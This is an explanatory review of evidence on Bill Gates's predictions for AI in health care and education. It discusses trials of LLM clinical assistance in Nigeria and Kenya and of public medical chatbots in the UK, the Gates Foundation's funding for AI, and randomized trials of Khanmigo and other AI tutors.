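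A study in Nigeria helps to choose between these interpretations, because doctors examined the patients as well as reading the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers 660 patients at two clinics in the city of Kano. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor on site independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the worker's two plans without being told which was which.

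The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after getting the AI's feedback, and said in 95% of cases that it had helped them provide better care. But the doctors on site found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI lowered that share by less than one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI led workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and it did not help them find more of the patients who had these conditions.

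Three academic doctors, working only from the written records of 59 of the patients, preferred the plans revised with AI. They might have been right, since much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics may have known more about the long-term risks. But the doctors on site knew things about the patients that weren't in the notes. The Penda results call for caution for the same reason, because the physicians who counted errors there also relied on written records.

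The usual safeguard of having a person make the final decision did not work very well in either country. People who need advice because they lack training will often find it hard to judge whether it is good. In Kano, the health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but they were barely better than chance at picking the ones that agreed with the doctor. In Nairobi, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed fewer than 20%, and the experts thought their response was unjustified in 716 cases.

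There has also been less regulation than Gates's conditions imply. Kenya's health ministry and an ethics committee approved the 2025 study, but the country's regulator for medical devices decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Rutunda and colleagues calculated that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked an AI one question per working day, having experts continuously check the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even if the experts were paid a tenth of the study's rate.

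### When patients ask the AI themselves

Gates's greater hope is for AI that patients can consult directly. In 2025 he said the dream was something so broad that it would be like having a doctor available who understands local conditions, but added that "we're not there yet". His comparison of AI with no care at all matters most here, because no health worker is present to catch a mistake.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary people do with medical help from AI. In a randomized trial led from Oxford, 1,298 adults in the UK read descriptions of medical problems and imagined having them at home. They had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would,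 mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. They mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases when talking with participants, partly because participants left out important symptoms. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion, and fewer than 34.5% of their final answers included a relevant condition. People without a language model were significantly better at identifying one. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and most people in both chose wrong.

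In one scenario, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Such reassurance is worse than none, at least for a patient who would otherwise have gone to hospital.

The trial doesn't directly test Gates's argument about Africa. The participants weren't ill, and those without a language model could search the internet, so the trial didn't compare a model with no help at all. The models tested are also well behind today's. However, they could already name the right condition almost every time in 2024, so more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much. To do better, a newer model would have to be better at asking for missing details and making its advice clear.

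Exam scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical licensing exam questions on the same topics as the scenarios. The models scored higher on the exam questions in 26 of 30 comparisons, and their scores had almost no relation to how well people did with their help. Bubeck had told Microsoft Research in 2025 that the US medical licensing exam was a great test for human beings but not for an AI, because "it's not asking the right questions." The AP Biology exam, on which a score of 5 first convinced Gates, has the same limitation, because an exam supplies all the relevant facts, while a patient may not know which ones matter.

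In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, drew on this and other research to advise patients not to use public language models for diagnosis or triage for now. That advice is sensible for someone who can call a doctor but harder to apply in a village without one. A trial there would need to compare people who have the AI with people who have only their usual sources of help.

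*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (2026) describes a trial in China with 2,113 people from urban and rural areas of 11 provinces. Those who used a chatbot and online lessons to prepare for a medical consultation scored 2.95 on a measure of health awareness, while those who went straight to the consultation scored 2.34. The result doesn't show that anyone became healthier, and because everyone had a consultation, the trial didn't test the chatbot as a replacement for one.

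### The foundation's billion dollars

The Gates Foundation has backed the essay's argument with substantial funding. In January 2026 Gates announced a $50 million project with OpenAI, called Horizon1000, to bring AI to clinics in Africa, starting in Rwanda. A $200 million partnership with Anthropic followed a few months later. It includes work to speed up vaccine development and give Anthropic's chatbot better data about local crops.

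In September the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years. Pollard (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* that about $400 million would go to health and the same to education. Farming would get roughly $100 million, for tools such as an app that advises on weather, pests and fertiliser. Roughly another $100 million would pay for datasets in languages that AI companies have neglected. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, conceded that this was a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on their commercial products.

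The announcement accompanied the *Goalkeepers 2026 Report*, the foundation's yearly review of progress on global development. It repeats the essay's claim about markets more bluntly, warning that market forces alone will produce AI made "by and for the richest people in the world." In October, Suzman introduced the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026) with lessons from the foundation's first 25 years. The lessons include listening to communities instead of assuming solutions from outside, building local capacity and letting governments set their own priorities.

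The claim about markets has held up fairly well. Companies did build general models that can answer Rwandan health workers' questions, and no charity had to train them. But OpenAI or the Gates Foundation helped pay for all three studies in Kenya and Nigeria, and it is unclear who else would have. At Penda, running the model cost only four cents per patient. The expensive parts are the electronic records, the coaching and the trials, which bring a company little profit when the patients are poor.

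The most serious criticism of the foundation's approach is that AI needs a working health system around it. *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA per salvare la salute* (Rinaldi, 2026) points out that most of these tools depend on clinics, electricity, roads and internet access, while cuts in foreign aid have closed thousands of clinics. Drones in Rwanda, for example, can deliver blood within minutes, but they need a clinic to receive it. The cuts have also affected child deaths, the problem Gates began with. The foundation projected that these deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time this century.

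According to Rinaldi, Suzman replied that the foundation is doing both. Conventional spending on health and education remains the basis for growth, and AI is meant to add to it. He also told Bishop, in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026), that efficiency gains from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut. This is more cautious than Gates's suggestion in January that innovation and AI could get global health back on track.

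Some tools need less infrastructure. *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes a PATH trial of a hotline that rural health workers in Nigeria can phone to consult an AI without an internet connection. But so far most of the evidence comes from well-run city clinics. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI might help more where care is worse, because there is more to improve. The Kano results are a reason not to count on that, since health workers there made many errors and the AI corrected few of them.

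Suzman's reply also leaves open whether additional money should go to AI or to staff. Abaluck and colleagues mention an earlier randomized trial in Nigeria in which adding one doctor to a public clinic improved the quality of care and patients' health. No AI tool in these studies has yet improved patients' health. But a doctor costs far more than four cents per patient, and there aren't enough doctors to hire, so AI could still be the better use of some of the money even if its benefits are small.

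## AI for education

Gates wrote in the essay that the best way to reduce inequality in the United States was to improve education. He admitted that computers had helped schools less than he and others in the industry had hoped. He considered educational games and Wikipedia good developments, but said they had not meaningfully affected any measure of student achievement. He expected AI to change that within five to ten years. The software would tailor lessons to each student's interests, measure their understanding, detect when they were losing interest, identify what motivated them and give immediate feedback.

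Gates's verdict on earlier software was a little harsh. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites experiments in which mathematics practice programs generally raised scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But students benefit only if they use the programs, and the median American user of Khan Academy practises for a few hours a year.

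### Why mathematics came first

Gates put mathematics first because basic skills in it help students in any career, and because scores were falling across the country, especially among Black, Latino and low-income students. In April 2023, at the ASU+GSV Summit, an education technology conference in San Diego, he added that little research or philanthropic money went into mathematics, and that progress in it was easier to measure than in writing. He had also sat in on a remedial course at a community college in Florida. Students with low scores had to pass such a course before training as nurses or police officers.

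Unfortunately, language models were also worst at mathematics. Gates said a model uses the same amount of computation for every token it generates, so it doesn't adjust its computation to the difficulty of a problem.

Gates wrote that learning would still depend on good relationships between students and teachers, which AI would "enhance—but never replace". Developers would have to train the models on diverse data so that the models were unbiased and reflected the cultures of the students using them. Low-income schools would need access to the tools, and students from poor households would need help to get online. Gates knew that teachers were worried about students using AI to write their essays, but he expected schools to adapt.

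### The 18-month prediction

Gates predicted at the San Diego conference that within 18 months AI would arrive in schools as "a teacher's aide" and comment on students' writing. After that, he said, it would "amp up what we're able to do in math". Later in the conversation he included math in the same 18 months, so the deadline for both predictions was October 2024. He also said that AI would become as good a tutor as any human ever could, but he gave no date.

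Some press coverage went further than Gates did. NDTV's *Bill Gates Says AI Chatbots Will Teach Children To Read, Write* (2023) said children would learn to read from chatbots within the 18 months, whereas Gates had described AI as a research assistant for people who can already read. GeekWire was more careful and reported that AI would "eventually" match human tutors.

Gates's prediction about writing was safe because, according to his essay, teachers were already using ChatGPT to comment on students' writing in March 2023. Models have since become much better at mathematics, as he predicted, but no one has shown that students have too. The largest trial of an AI mathematics tutor in public schools only started in autumn 2024, and it found no clear gain in its first year.

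Gates was more perceptive about motivation. He said in San Diego that he wouldn't expect AI to help with it immediately, and that only a very small percentage of students use unlimited practice when they can get it. He had been more hopeful in his essay a month earlier, where he conceded that AI would need much more training and development to understand what motivates a particular student, but still expected such software within five to ten years. His San Diego remarks better predicted what happened with Khanmigo.

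### How Khanmigo works

Khan Academy used its early access to GPT-4 to build Khanmigo and launched it as a limited pilot on the day OpenAI released the model. Khanmigo is a chat window beside the exercises, with access to the problem the student is working on. It replies with hints, questions and small steps instead of the answer, so that the student still has to do the thinking.

Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase an exchange about the area of a triangle. The student had written 48, and Khanmigo asked how they got it. When the student said they had multiplied 6 by 8, Khanmigo told them this was the area of a rectangle and asked if they remembered what to do next for a triangle. According to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi et al., 2026), students can also see worked examples and, after submitting their own attempt, discuss the correct solution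 with the AI.

A tutor of this kind has to judge the student's work correctly, which GPT-4 often failed to do at first. On *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates*, Khan said the results were poor when his team just asked the model whether a student was right. So they told it to write out its own reasoning first, hidden from the student, and compare the student's response with that reasoning before replying. Khan said the mathematics "improved dramatically", although he gave no figures. Gates's remark about tokens suggests why this worked. If a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, writing out the reasoning allows more computation before it judges the answer.

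### The Tennessee trial

The best evidence on Khanmigo comes from Hamilton County, Tennessee, where Oreopoulos and Low ran a randomized trial in 18 middle schools over two school years, from 2024 to 2026. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions in small groups. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included other mathematics software, but none with an AI that students could talk to.

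Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. Their scores on the district's mathematics test rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year more than the comparison group's, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference was 0.02 in the first year, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more.

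The AI probably had little to do with these gains. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo had found hourly gains of 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms. Among students with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more, but after accounting for skills mastered, the researchers found no link between chatting more and improving more. This isn't proof, because students chose how much to chat and the trial didn't separate the effects of the exercises from those of the AI.

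The chat records suggest a simple explanation, which is that students hardly used the AI. In the second year 96% of them sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. Even when they made a mistake in an exercise, the median student asked for help only 17% of the time. Most of the messages contained little mathematics:

| Type of message | Share |
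| --- | --- |
| Short answers to Khanmigo's questions, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or steps of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", and requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, such as requests for jokes | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret, because a student who types only a number may be making no effort or may be doing exactly what Khanmigo asked. Other messages are clearer. One student demanded the answer, saying they had already got the question wrong, so there was no point in doing it again.

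In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan (2026) argued for focusing on the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year, which was 0.14 standard deviations. About two in five students had left the remedial sessions by the end, mostly because their scores had improved, but the lower estimates still included them. He also pointed out that the trial compared Khan Academy with other software rather than with nothing.

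Both points are reasonable, but Khan described the 0.14 as a result for students who stayed all year, which isn't how the researchers calculated it. They scaled up the effect on everyone according to the share of students still taking part. This assumes that students stop benefiting when they leave the sessions, so if the benefits last, 0.14 is too high. It is also an estimate for the whole package, and Khan conceded that students rarely used Khanmigo. Tennessee's own state test will be a useful check when the results are ready, because Khan Academy uses scores from the district's test to choose each student's exercises.

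### Khan's reassessment

Khan had reached much the same conclusion about Khanmigo before the trial came out. In a 2023 TED talk he had said that AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". But in April 2026 he told the education news site Chalkbeat that for many students Khanmigo had been "a non-event". The Star-Telegram reprinted the interview as *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which some will do but most won't.

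Kristen DiCerbo, the chief learning officer, gave another reason in the same article: students aren't good at asking questions. A student who doesn't understand negative numbers may not know that this is why their algebra keeps going wrong. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo early on, said her students were frustrated that it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer. Her superintendent was more positive and said students had become much better at using it.

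Some readers took the interview to mean that AI tutoring had failed. Khan replied in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he had been talking about the first version, which "did not change student learning as much as many of us hoped". Khan Academy had decided to rebuild the product in January 2025, and the new version reached school districts in summer 2026. Khanmigo now asks students to explain their answers during practice instead of waiting for them to open a chat.

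It's too early to know whether the redesign will work, but one result from the trial is discouraging. In January 2026 Khan Academy changed the old version so that the chat opened by itself shortly after the page loaded, and the share of exercises in which students sent a message didn't detectably change. The redesign goes further, but students can still ignore it.

### The gains in Newark

In the same reply, Khan cited improved state mathematics scores in Newark, New Jersey, as a sign of what good content, teachers and "thoughtful AI" can do together. The scores come from Khan Academy's own three-year study. Yamkovenko's *Khan Academy Improves State Test Scores* says the study covered about 8,000 students in 13 schools. According to Khan Academy, students who learned 60 additional skills on its platform gained an average of 6 points on the state test, compared with an average of 2 across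 the state.

These figures are about Khan Academy's exercises, not Khanmigo. The study counted the skills that students learned through practice and took its baseline from 2021–22, before Khanmigo existed. Two years later, Khanmigo was still a pilot at First Avenue School, according to Chalkbeat's *Newark Public Schools receives $25K grant from Gates Foundation* (2024). The exercises may not fully explain the higher scores either, because students who get through 60 extra skills in a year are probably working harder in general, which would raise their scores whatever software they used.

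Gates visited First Avenue in May 2024. In *My trip to the frontier of AI education*, Gates (2024) wrote that it was still early days but that he had seen "the incredible potential of the technology". His foundation has since published *From Disruption to Discovery*, an article about a Newark eighth grader. Its subtitle says AI is transforming mathematics for students like him, which is a stronger claim than the Newark study supports.

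### Designs that worked better

Khanmigo's refusal to give answers may have limited its popularity, but a trial in Turkey supports this approach. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some secondary school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students solved more practice problems than their classmates, then did worse in an exam without AI. A version limited to tutor-like guidance avoided this harm. Bastani told Axios, in *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024), that students with unrestricted access use it "as a crutch" and don't seem to realise it.

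Withholding answers can prevent damage, but it doesn't help a student who never opens the chat. Most of the designs that clearly helped didn't rely on students to open it. In a British trial that Oreopoulos and Low describe, the chat opened when a student's answer revealed a misconception. An AI drafted the tutor's messages, and a human tutor checked them before sending. Students did at least as well as those whose tutors worked without AI. In Ghana, students at eleven schools used Rori, an AI mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, twice a week at school and gained about 0.36 standard deviations. That is much more than in Tennessee, although practice software tends to help more where the usual teaching is weak.

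Oreopoulos and his colleagues tested the same idea in a smaller experiment in Hamilton County. Chalkbeat reported that the AI appeared without students asking for it, and that they had to answer each question correctly before continuing. Students with the AI worked more slowly but more accurately. A week later, without it, they did slightly better than the control group, though the difference was too small to be sure of.

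Another approach is to give the AI to a human tutor, who can motivate the student. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports a randomized trial in which an AI suggested to tutors what they might say next. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a session, and up to 9 points more likely if the tutor was lower-rated. The effect on a year's learning looks much smaller. The researchers roughly estimated a gain of 0.024 standard deviations on an end-of-year test, or about one percentile for an average student.

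Setting aside time for an AI tutor doesn't ensure that students use it. Stanford researchers ran two trials of an AI reading tutor with about 350 elementary school students, who were supposed to use it for at least an hour a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Encouragement from human tutors added only one to four minutes, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), and reading scores didn't improve.

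When students do engage, AI can teach very well. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, and found equivalent gains. The AI planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems with little guidance from the researchers. At Harvard, physics undergraduates learned roughly twice as much from a specially designed AI tutor as from a good interactive class, as measured by a test taken straight afterwards. These tutors are close to what Gates meant by a tutor as good as any human. But their students aren't the ones he most wanted AI to help. People who study for the GRE or take physics at Harvard are much like the young Gates, who bought a second copy of his mathematics textbook so that he could work at home in secret.

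### The forecast in December 2026

Parts of Gates's forecast have come true. AI tutors give immediate feedback in ordinary language and can explain a particular mistake. They have also become cheap. Meyer's *It's Pretty Clear That These Math Students Aren't Interested in Learning* quotes a press report that an early Khanmigo pilot cost districts $60 per student on top of a $10 annual fee. In Tennessee, the whole package cost about $15. Price is therefore a smaller obstacle for poor schools than Gates feared, though they still need devices and teachers with time to supervise.

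Gates forecast software that can detect when students are losing interest and re-engage them, but it hasn't arrived. This is the most important part of his forecast, because the students he was most worried about are often the least likely to ask for help. Good human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations and costs several thousand dollars per student per year. Even by Khan's preferred figure, Khan Academy with Khanmigo achieved less than half that gain, and most of its effect probably came from the exercises.

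Gates has become more worried. Walsh (2026), in *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education*, quotes his August essay, in which he writes that AI could help people learn more than ever but "could also lead to many people learning less". Gates cited a study that linked heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, especially among the young. The link could exist because weaker thinkers rely more on AI, so the Turkish trial is better evidence for his concern. He now wants AI to give answers freely when it explains new ideas, but to withhold them later when it checks whether a student has understood.

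A revolution in teaching by March 2028, the earliest date in Gates's prediction, looks unlikely. Schools have only just received the redesigned Khanmigo, and nobody has yet shown that an AI tutor can raise scores across ordinary classrooms as much as a human tutor can. A revolution by 2033, the later date, is harder to rule out. AI that can talk, watch a student work and remember past lessons might hold a child's attention better than a chat window does. Oreopoulos thinks AI tutors may improve as they become more like human ones, but Chalkbeat asked whether anyone should want children to find a chatbot that human.
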